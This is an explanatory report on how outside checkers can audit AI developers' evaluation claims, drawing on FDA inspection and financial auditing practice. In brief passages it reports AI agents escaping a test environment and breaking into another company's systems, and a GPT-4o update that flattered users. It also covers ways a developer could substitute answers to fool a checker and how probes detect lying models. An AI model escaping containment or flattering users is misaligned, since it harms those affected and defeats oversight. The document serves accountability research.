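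The nine chances add up to 300%, or exactly three re-runs. The checker can draw these as in monetary-unit sampling, by laying the nine results end to end along a line 300 units long, with each result taking up as many units as its percentage. The checker then picks a random starting point between 1 and 100 and selects the results at that point and at 100 and 200 units beyond it. With the results in the table's order, a start of 37 selects software engineering, medical questions and legal document review. The checker should shuffle the nine results first, because a fixed order makes some combinations impossible.

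The scores are rough, and small disagreements matter near the cut-off. If another person gave software engineering a 4 for consequence, its product would be 16, putting it in the group that is certain to be re-run. It would be sensible for two people to score the list separately before comparing. In practice, some tests will also cost more to re-run than others. The checker can allow for this in the random draw, but shouldn't in the certain group, because cheap question-and-answer tests would push out long agent tests that matter more.

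### Choosing by risk or by chance

A checker who chose purely by risk would re-run the six results with the highest products, which account for 77 of the twelve results' total of 93, or 83%. Drawing six results purely at random would be a serious waste on a small budget, because they would account for only 50% of the total on average. A random draw would leave out the 38% result half the time and include all three top results only one time in 11.

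But developers can't predict a random choice, whereas under purely risk-based choice, a developer who can guess the risk scores knows that the bottom six results won't be checked. Random choice also leaves no scores for anyone to dispute or lobby to change. And it gives the checker a representative sample of the whole list, while checking only where errors seem likely reveals nothing about the rest.

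Research on auditing suggests that people put more effort into work that is likely to be inspected. In Bhaskar's experiment, reported in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, participants played auditors with two clients over 20 rounds. Some faced inspections, which were more likely to cover the riskier client and penalized too little effort. Inspections increased effort only for the riskier client. For the safer client, participants facing inspections more often approved the accounts despite a strong signal that the accounts were wrong. Detzen, Gold and Wright found a similar pattern among 182 experienced auditors, who planned more hours for accounts that inspectors were likely to examine and fewer for others, even when the others had a high risk of error.

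An AI company's testing team working to a release date could easily behave the same way. Bhaskar attributes the worse decisions to anxiety and suspects the effect occurs only when resources are tight. Bhaskar acknowledges that random selection might also make auditors more anxious, and their decisions worse, if they feel unable to manage the risk of inspection.

A checker's habits can also make false results easier to hide. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes a game in which auditors concentrated on the accounts that looked risky, although managers could exploit this by falsifying the others. Auditors who had to think about how managers would respond did more work, and put nearly all the extra effort into the "low-risk" accounts. Before drawing the sample, an AI checker could ask where a developer who had seen the risk scores would hide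 a false result.

The mixed procedure seems the best compromise. In the worked example it covers 75% of the total product on average, about 8 percentage points less than purely risk-based choice, but it gives every result some chance of being re-run. Financial regulators use a similar approach. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* directs auditors to include "an element of unpredictability", for instance by testing small items they would normally skip or by arriving unannounced. The PCAOB also chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk and the rest at random, according to its *Basics of Inspections*.

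Knowing each result's chance of selection also lets the checker estimate how many errors went unexamined. The translation score had a 15% chance of selection, so if it turns out to be false, it counts as 1 / 0.15, or about seven, false results. This estimate is almost useless with nine results, but it would become informative over dozens of system cards.

### Who chooses, and when the developer learns

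The checker should choose which results to re-run, because a developer would naturally offer the ones it was sure of. Brundage and colleagues say developers currently have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They want auditors to set their own criteria instead of just validating approaches the company has already selected. Readers often can't tell how much influence a company had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The average was 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for their access and resources.

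Checkers may want to stay on good terms with a developer or get attention for a scandal. They can limit suspicion that these motives affected which results they chose by setting the scoring rules before the system card appears and taking the random starting point from a public source, such as a lottery draw on a date named in advance. The developer should be able to correct factual mistakes in the list of claims, but have no say in the selection.

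The developer should learn which results were selected only after all its results are final. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains that inspectors choose from completed audits, so a firm cannot do better work on the ones they pick. For a check before release, the developer could submit all its results to the checker, who would then draw the sample. The developer would have to keep the model version, harness and records for all twelve results, because it would not know which the checker would need. The checker should also request the materials for all twelve, since requesting only six would reveal the selection.

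Announcing the selection method in advance may help deter misreporting. Culverhouse College of Business' *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research in which managers were less likely to commit fraud when they knew that auditors were anticipating their tactics. An AI checker could publish the criteria and the 10% minimum while keeping the individual scores private until the draw. The checker should also save the system card as first published. Correcting a result before learning which ones were selected is ordinary good practice for a developer, but if the developer corrects a selected result afterwards, the checker should report it as an error.

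## How the FDA picks clinical trial sites to inspect

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The evidence comes from clinical trials that the company, called the sponsor, runs or pays for itself. A large trial takes place at dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics, each with a doctor who enrols patients, treats them and records the results. The FDA can visit only a few of these sites, so it has to choose which ones to inspect. Someone checking an AI developer's results has to make a similar choice when a system card reports more evaluations than they can re-run.

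*Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection* (Hein, Rantou and Schuette, 2019) studied five applications with an average of 304 sites each. The smallest had 29 sites and about 135 patients, and the largest had nearly 700 sites and 15,000 patients. The FDA generally inspects three to five doctors per application, according to GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Four visits would cover 1.3% of the sites in an application with 304.

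These visits are part of the FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which also inspects sponsors, their contractors and the ethics boards that approve trials. The FDA has the legal authority to inspect trial sites but is not legally required to. It aims to pick the sites within 45 days of receiving a new drug application and to finish the whole review, including inspections, within 10 months.

### The data that sponsors submit

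To rank hundreds of sites quickly, the FDA needs the same information about each one. FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) sets out what sponsors must send for every major trial:

- a list of all the sites and contractors, with the protocol, which is the trial's written plan
- a summary dataset describing each site
- listings of the individual patients at each site

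FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2024) specifies that the summary dataset includes the number of patients in each treatment group at a site and their results on the trial's main measure, so a reviewer can see whether the drug did unusually well there. The patient listings cover everyone who agreed to take part and, for anyone who was never treated, give the reason. They also include side effects, dropouts and departures from the protocol.

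The listings contain raw data as well as final results. In a pain trial where patients keep a diary, the sponsor lists both the diary scores and the result calculated from them. An inspector at the site can compare the listed scores with the diary.

### From risk score to visit

The FDA began a pilot of its site selection tool in 2010. Hein and colleagues report that the developers interviewed FDA experts, who identified 21 attributes that might predict a bad inspection and ranked them by importance. The tool converts each attribute into a risk value, weights the values and adds them up. GAO says the tool now uses 23 attributes, including enrolment, the treatment result, severe side effects or deaths, and complaints. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, also lists past inspections, the doctor's experience and the country. The site data also cover doctors' financial interests, but Hein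 and colleagues found that this field was completely empty in some studies. The tool now uses AI in some form, according to FDA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2024).

The tool only ranks the sites, and FDA staff choose which ones to inspect. They may also consider recommendations from the medical and statistical reviewers and the experience of inspectors. In the applications for which GAO had data, about two-thirds of the doctors worked abroad, yet most inspections of doctors took place in the US. FDA officials told GAO that American sites show how a drug performs alongside usual American care, and that visiting them takes less time. Both reasons are sensible, but favoring American sites makes it easier to predict which sites the FDA will inspect.

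McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, describe what happens next. The FDA normally announces a routine visit in advance. The inspector follows a memo on what to examine, checks the records, and gives the site a written list of any apparent violations. The inspector then recommends one of three outcomes:

- **No action indicated:** the inspector found nothing objectionable.
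- **Voluntary action indicated:** there were problems, but the FDA leaves the site to correct them.
- **Official action indicated:** the problems justify regulatory action, such as a warning letter or proceedings to bar the doctor from future trials.

Headquarters makes the final decision, and between fiscal years 2012 and 2020 it downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections that inspectors had recommended for official action. FDA officials told GAO that sites sometimes produce missing documents after the visit. If the protocol is vague, a doctor can apply it inconsistently without committing a violation. Most studies comparing a generic drug with the original are even harder to fault, because the rules for them do not specifically require anyone to follow the protocol or keep study records.

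### How much the inspections cover and find

The FDA has never had a complete list of trial sites, so nobody knows exactly what share it inspects. The best-known estimate comes from *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The review counted 2,856 inspections involving a site visit in fiscal years 2000 through 2005, used a public trial registry to estimate the number of sites, and estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of them.

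FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* gives more recent results for inspections of trial doctors:

| Fiscal year | Inspections classified | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 429 | 110 | 5 |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 | 82 | 5 |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 | 87 | 9 |
| 2023 | 681 | 536 | 136 | 9 |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |

Official action followed 43 of these 2,775 inspections, or 1.5%. Common findings included departures from the protocol, poor records and unreported side effects.

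These totals include trials of medical devices and visits prompted by complaints. Routine inspections for drug applications lead to official action even less often, with McGuire and colleagues finding nine cases in 2,836 inspections between 2017 and 2023, or 0.3%. They report that most official-action findings come from "for-cause" inspections, which the FDA carries out when someone has reported a possible problem. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 reports a year, mostly from ethics boards. Inspectors unsurprisingly find more when someone has already seen something wrong, but the difference also suggests that a risk score is a poor substitute for a report from someone who has seen a problem.

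Inspections rarely lead to official action, but they can still affect the review of a drug application. GAO cites a preliminary FDA analysis of brand-name drug applications that received inspections in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. For 21% of them, reviewers recommended a step such as excluding data or asking for more information before the final decision.

### Looking for odd sites in the data

Central statistical monitoring is a way to find suspicious sites by comparing each site's data with data from the other sites. All the sites in a trial follow the same protocol, so their data should look similar, apart from chance and known differences between patients. A doctor who invents blood pressure readings may make them vary too little, or copy the same reading from one visit to the next.

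The FDA has tried choosing sites with software from CluePoints. Wang, Schuette and Kam explain in *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA* that the software runs many tests on each site's data, covering averages, variation between patients, repeated values and how many dates fall on a weekend. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the site were like the others. The software combines the p-values into one score for each site, with smaller p-values giving a higher score. In practice, Wang and colleagues recommend only large sites with very high scores for inspection.

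A high score is a reason to look at a site, but it does not prove fraud, because the cause could be a badly calibrated thermometer, careless reporting or an unusual group of patients. The method works best with at least ten sites, and it cannot detect a trial in which all the data are false, because no site would stand out.

Hein and colleagues found that the expert risk score and the statistical software rarely picked the same sites, though they should often have agreed if both were good at finding bad ones. Across the five applications, the correlation between the two rankings averaged about 0.2, and in at least one application it was negative. The researchers also tried models trained on the results of past inspections. No method was clearly the most accurate, and there were too few inspection results for a proper statistical test.

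The risk tool helped choose which sites to inspect in three of the five applications, so the results provide little evidence about sites with low scores. More inspections of the same kind would not fully solve this, but inspecting a few randomly chosen sites in each application would help.

Even with a good risk score, the FDA would often miss serious problems because it visits so few sites. Suppose that 3 of 300 sites have serious problems, and the score flags all three along with 30 sound sites. If the FDA visits four of the 33 flagged sites at random, it has a 33% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, compared with 4% if it picks four at random from all 300.

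### When a site fails

By the time of a routine inspection the trial is usually over, so the site cannot correct its work. The FDA's reviewers have to decide whether they can still trust the result. They can repeat the analysis without the site's data, which the FDA calls a sensitivity analysis. They can also ask for more information or inspect more sites. If the drug still appears safe and effective, the FDA may approve it and work out with the sponsor what the label should say about the smaller number of patients.

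When the FDA decides which sites to inspect, a site's enrolment and its treatment result both matter, because one site can account for most of a drug's apparent benefit. Suppose a trial gives 500 patients a drug and 500 a placebo, and 270 (54%) improve on the drug and 230 (46%) on the placebo. A gap of 8 percentage points in a trial of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance. Then an inspector finds invented records at a site with 40 patients in each group, where 36 improved on the drug and only 8 on the placebo. Without that site, which had 8% of the patients, 234 of 460 (51%) improved on the drug and 222 of 460 (48%) on the placebo, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

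### What carries over to AI evaluations

FDA inspectors check trial data against records and do not repeat the trial. The closest equivalent in AI is reading the transcripts and logs from the developer's own test, so the FDA's results are weak evidence about how well re-running works. Unlike a re-run, records can show attempts that the developer threw away. The FDA's rule that sponsors must account for every patient who agreed to take part would therefore be worth copying. An AI developer could list every run it started and explain why it left any out of its reported results.

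Records are better evidence when the company that benefits from them does not control them. A trial site keeps its own patient records, so a sponsor that altered its dataset would risk contradicting them. An AI developer usually holds both the score and the logs behind it. Some FDA inspectors told GAO that when they request documents remotely, the site has time to edit them or create new ones. An AI developer would have the same opportunity, but it could address this by giving an outsider a cryptographic hash of the logs as soon as each test ends. The hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the logs later.

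The FDA's legal access is harder to replicate. Federal law lets its inspectors examine and copy trial records, whereas Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could see. A standard data format doesn't require such legal power, but adopting one without it may take a long time. According to FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of Marketing Application Content* (2024), the agency published a draft of its format in 2012, and the final version becomes compulsory only in December 2026. AI developers have more to change, since most published results omit even the basic settings.

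Vague protocols cause trouble for the FDA, and vague descriptions of AI evaluations could cause similar trouble for checkers. If a developer writes in its system card only that the model had "standard tools", a checker who finds an unusually weak scaffold cannot show that the developer departed from its description. If the developer instead fixed a specific written test plan before the test, the checker could compare the plan with what happened.

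Central statistical monitoring would not work well across a system card, because there is no reason to expect a mathematics score to resemble a cyberattack score. It might work within a single test. A checker could compare the model's result on each task with earlier models' results and look closely at easy tasks that the new model failed. As with trial sites, an odd pattern could have an innocent cause.

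A checker can also exclude bad data within a test, without rerunning it, if the developer releases the result for each task. In the invented case of the 38% score, suppose a checker finds that a bug made 20 of the 200 tasks impossible and that the model failed all of them. The corrected score is 76 out of 180, or 42%, which is above the 40% threshold, so the developer has to apply the stricter security.

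But if the whole test is unreliable, there may be nothing left to analyse. A drug trial with 300 sites can usually exclude one and still support a conclusion, while a single evaluation may be the only evidence that a model is below a threshold. If that evaluation fails the check, the developer can no longer justify saying that the model is below 40%. It should run a sound test before relying on that claim, or apply the stricter security in the meantime.

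## Which kinds of evaluation can be re-run

In the worked example, the checker could afford six re-runs, which all cost the same. In practice, a checker can repeat some tests in an afternoon with a public list of questions and an ordinary customer account, but others would require a laboratory, 150 volunteers and a summer.

Re-running an evaluation can require the tasks, the right version of the model, computing power, people and time. The table shows roughly whether each of eight kinds of evaluation can be re-run. Some kinds overlap; for instance, testers often switch off a model's safeguards before testing it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

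| Kind of evaluation | What the checker needs | Main cost | Time | Can a checker re-run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | Ordinary access to the model | Computing, usually cheap | Hours | Yes |
| Private question sets | The questions, and ordinary access | Computing, usually cheap | Hours | Yes, if the owner shares the questions |
| Agent tasks in software environments | The tasks, scaffold and token budget, and ordinary access | Computing, from a few dollars to thousands | Hours to days | Yes |
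| Cyber ranges | The range, and usually a model without cyber safeguards | Computing, about $170 to $430 per attempt in a recent test | Days | Yes, if the range's owner and the developer both help |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists, and often a model without safeguards | Experts' time | Days to weeks | Only loosely, because new experts will try different things |
| Human uplift trials | Volunteers, a laboratory and the original models | Thousands of hours of people's time | Months | Hardly ever |
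| Tests of models without safeguards | A special version of the model | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Only if the developer provides the model, or has published its weights |
| Measurements from internal use | Company records and interviews | Investigators' time | Days to weeks | No, but a checker can examine the records |

### Question sets and agent tasks

Tests that a computer can run and mark are the easiest to repeat. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, expects in its guide *Best Practice* that these will be among the first tests new outside evaluators run. Software such as Inspect and Moonshot includes many public benchmarks. The guide recommends keeping questions or answers private so that models aren't trained on them, but a checker then needs the owner's permission to repeat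 the test.

Agent tasks cost more because the model may take hundreds of steps and the checker pays for the tokens in each one. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on agent benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. A copy of the article on traeai adds that an independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 agent runs. If each run covered a whole benchmark, as the article defines a run, running a model through one benchmark cost about $190 on average.

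The cost of a full run varies by four orders of magnitude across benchmarks, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. One run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model, before any savings from caching (reusing text the model has already processed). Repeating the hypothetical test of 200 AI research tasks would cost about $370 at the leaderboard's average price per attempt. If each task used as much computing as a typical attempt on the cyber range described below, the whole test would cost about $34,000.

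A re-run with a simpler scaffold or a smaller token budget than the developer used could be much cheaper, but it is a different test. Hugging Face cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI points out that a failure may then mean only that the budget was too small. A checker who cut the budget and got a lower score than the developer would therefore learn very little about whether the reported score was accurate.

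### Cyber ranges

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run cost about $50. AISI ran the newer model 12 times, so repeating those runs would cost roughly $2,000, which is very cheap for a result that supports OpenAI's rating of the model's cyber abilities as "Critical".

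The price does not include the range, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. A checker who could not borrow it would have to build another one, and that would be a new test. The checker would also have to decide whether to fix a setup error that, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), gave the model a head start. Fixing it would give a better measure of the model's ability, but the test would no longer be the one AISI published, so a lower score would not show that AISI had misreported anything.

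GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so even two or three attempts would be a useful check. Less consistent results need more attempts. On an earlier range, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a checker who makes three attempts has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no successes, compared with 3% for ten attempts.

### Tests that depend on people

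A human uplift trial measures whether AI makes people better at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one so far in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other half only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

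The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

Even with the money, a checker could not recreate the conditions. Participants could switch between models, and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during the trial. The companies had also turned off the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at using AI, so new volunteers would also differ from the original ones.

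Even a perfect repeat of the trial would be weak evidence about whether the original report was accurate. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and a few more successes in either group would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A checker can repeat the analysis without repeating the trial. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers from a public source. A checker with the data could confirm the assignment and recalculate the results, but would have to trust the laboratory measurements.

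Expert assessments are hard to repeat because the results depend on what the experts think of trying. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request, and to score how much it would help a novice. A second panel might reach a different verdict even if OpenAI had reported the first assessment perfectly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this kind of assessment from red-teaming, in which people try to break particular safeguards, but red-teaming is hard to repeat for the same reason.

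Measurements from internal use, such as how often a company's own AI agents misbehaved last month, cannot be re-run because they describe past events. Outsiders can investigate those events instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes one such investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

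### Leaks, hazards and short deadlines

Re-running an evaluation that uses private questions can leak them. A developer that shares its questions has to trust the checker to keep them private, and a checker that sends its own questions to a developer's model gives the developer a copy. OpenAI offers some assessors "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store their queries, but outsiders cannot verify this.

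The records of some tests are dangerous to share. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown security flaws in real software and hardware. A complete record of a success could help criminals attack products still in use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, see a similar risk in transcripts that mention particular pathogens or ways around safeguards. They suggest redacting details that are not essential to the result and restricting the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security.

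Sharing the model can also be dangerous, because a version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Developers therefore have good reason to be selective about who gets one. The public version is a poor substitute because its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent an evaluator from running enough tests.

Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer repeat its results unless the weights are public. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to models that newer ones have replaced. Because only a few evaluators would use a retired model, keeping it available would probably cost developers little compared with running a popular one.

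Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours each would take nearly eight days if done one after another, so AISI presumably ran several at once.

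Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot develop new tests or repeat failed ones. A re-run should be less affected than a new test, because the developer can hand over the tasks and harness before the model is ready. An uplift trial can't be shortened in the same way. The biology trial had 39 sessions on working days and took about twice as long as the EU's 20 days.

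### What a checker can do instead

**Re-scoring saved transcripts** is the obvious choice when generating new answers would cost too much. It can reveal a faulty grader, and Charnock and colleagues say full transcripts may also show whether a low score reflects the model's real limits or too little effort by the testers. But reviewers cannot tell from transcripts supplied by the developer whether the developer kept every run or whether the stated model wrote them.

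**Watching the developer run the test** removes some of that doubt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors observe evaluations alongside the developer's researchers. An inspector can see the number of attempts, any crashes and the final score without taking away the questions or the model. Confirming that the tested model is the one the developer sells is much harder, and an inspector with enough access to do so becomes a security risk. The inspector also sees only the official run and won't know how many times the developer rehearsed it.

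**Method review** replaced a re-run for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. To learn how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI did the retraining itself. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to repeat this. Over several weeks, OpenAI instead gave assessors its methods and records of the test runs. It changed the retraining on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions.

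The assessors still had to take OpenAI's results on trust. In this unusual case, a well-funded outsider could retrain the published model and check them, but too late to affect the release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

**A secure enclave** is a protected part of a computer chip that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart explain how it could let a developer and a checker run a test without revealing their secrets to each other:

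1. Both sides approve the code that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the model's weights, and the checker loads the questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates a hash of the weights and code.
4. The chip signs the hash with a private key, so that the checker can tell where it came from.
5. The checker compares the hash with one from the model that customers use.

The final step only works if the customers' model also runs in an enclave. Even a trivial update will make the hashes differ, and developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could forge a signature, which is a serious worry when the company being checked owns the hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the method was one to four years away. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered enclaves too inefficient for reliable large-scale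 use.

**A cryptographic proof** would give similar assurance through mathematics, without trusting a chip. VAIL, a project that promotes the idea, describes a proof that a particular model produced the stated answers when a particular harness gave it particular questions. The developer generates the proof, and anyone can check it quickly without seeing the weights. The proof would fail if the developer had changed the model, questions, harness or answers.

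A developer could still publish a proof of only its best run, and the proof would not show whether the model had trained on the questions. Charnock and colleagues say such proofs also need to become more efficient for large computations. The proofs would be most useful for models the developer has not released, because a checker with ordinary access can already repeat most question sets cheaply.

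### Trading access for queries and computing

Companies resist giving outsiders access to their models' internals, so a checker may have to decide whether more queries or more computing power would be an adequate substitute. Goyal and colleagues studied this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

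One experiment used probes to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. It tested 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. With reasonably large probes, extra queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A benchmark score is also an average of a model's outputs, so a checker who only wants to repeat one can probably accept ordinary access in return for more queries.

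The balance was very different when the probes had to detect a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers, each answering yes or no about a set of five numbers. The developer reported either the classifier's real response or its response to a different input. To make the deception hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

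The measure of success was the chance that a probe would rate a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 50%, even with 1,400 queries per model, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it.

Seeing more of the model's calculation helped. The raw score behind each answer added 8 percentage points on average, and the last hidden layer, the stage just before the output, added another 6. The middle layer added almost nothing and the first layer added 5, bringing the average to roughly 69%. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement, and larger probes rarely helped.

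If the same is true of large AI models, a developer could secretly substitute another model's answers during a re-run, and extra queries would not help the checker notice. But the checker may have a better chance than these probes did, because a paragraph of text contains far more clues than a single "yes". However, Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of honest and dishonest responses, which a real checker would rarely have. A developer could also fake the internal data, though Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing an answer.

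They also tested whether probes could tell when four large language models were lying. Without access to the hidden layers, training on 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 90% on the same measure. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 92% and 3,000 gave 98%. Probes with the most data and access averaged 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 67% on new kinds. Training on more transcripts often made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of the original ones.

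## Confirming that the same model is being tested

In the invented case, the developer reported 38% and the checker got 44%. Both figures could be correct if the developer changed the model between the two tests. A checker who can't rule this out has no grounds for alleging misreporting, and a developer that did misreport can blame an update. Matching scores are also less reassuring when the model may have changed, because an update could happen to bring the model's score in line with a false figure.

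### What a model name covers

Most outsiders reach a closed model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Each request includes a model name that determines where the request goes, but the serving configuration behind that name can vary. This configuration includes everything that can affect the output: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), safety filters, settings, software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that developers change these parts on separate schedules, often without changing the name. Users in different regions or with different account types may also get different configurations on the same day.

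Some model names, such as "gpt-4o", are aliases that the developer can point at a newer version at any time. A snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", is a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. A checker should ask for the snapshot, but cannot directly confirm that nothing behind it has changed.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a model changing while keeping the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version began reaching ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old model, the new model, the new model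 with different instructions, and the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

OpenAI's own tests of the new version had generally looked good, so re-running them would probably not have revealed the change. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged. However, the episode concerned ChatGPT, and dated snapshots in the API are meant to protect users from such updates.

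### The Llama 4 Maverick case

A published score may also have come from a different model than the one released. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, Meta promoted the model with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In the same sentence, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

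LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

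In Meta's partial defence, LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not explain that the score did not show how the model it was releasing would perform, and a reader who missed three words of the announcement would have attributed the score to the released model.

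Anyone could download Maverick, so LMArena could test the released model itself. If Meta had kept the weights private, outsiders could have tested only the version Meta offered through its API.

### System fingerprints

OpenAI's API could return a code with each response, called a system fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. OpenAI advised customers to treat a new code as a sign that the system behind the model's name had changed.

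Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a checker could rely on these codes. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 of them, split equally among six OpenAI model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, always using the same prompt, account and settings.

| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
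| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Even for the most stable snapshot, two responses picked at random from those two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. A checker who treated a new fingerprint as a sign of a new model would report a model change in almost every re-run.

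The results show that the serving configuration rotates constantly, even behind a dated name, but not that the models behaved differently. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes without comparing answers, and OpenAI has never published exactly what the code depends on. A new code might mean only that a different group of chips handled the request. A real change to the weights could also easily go unnoticed among so many codes.

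The fingerprints were more useful for finding out which snapshot an alias pointed to. Of the 137 codes that appeared under the gpt-4o alias, 121 also appeared under the August 2024 snapshot and none under the other two GPT-4o snapshots. But OpenAI now marks the feature as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API, so future checkers may not be able to use it.

### Model equality testing

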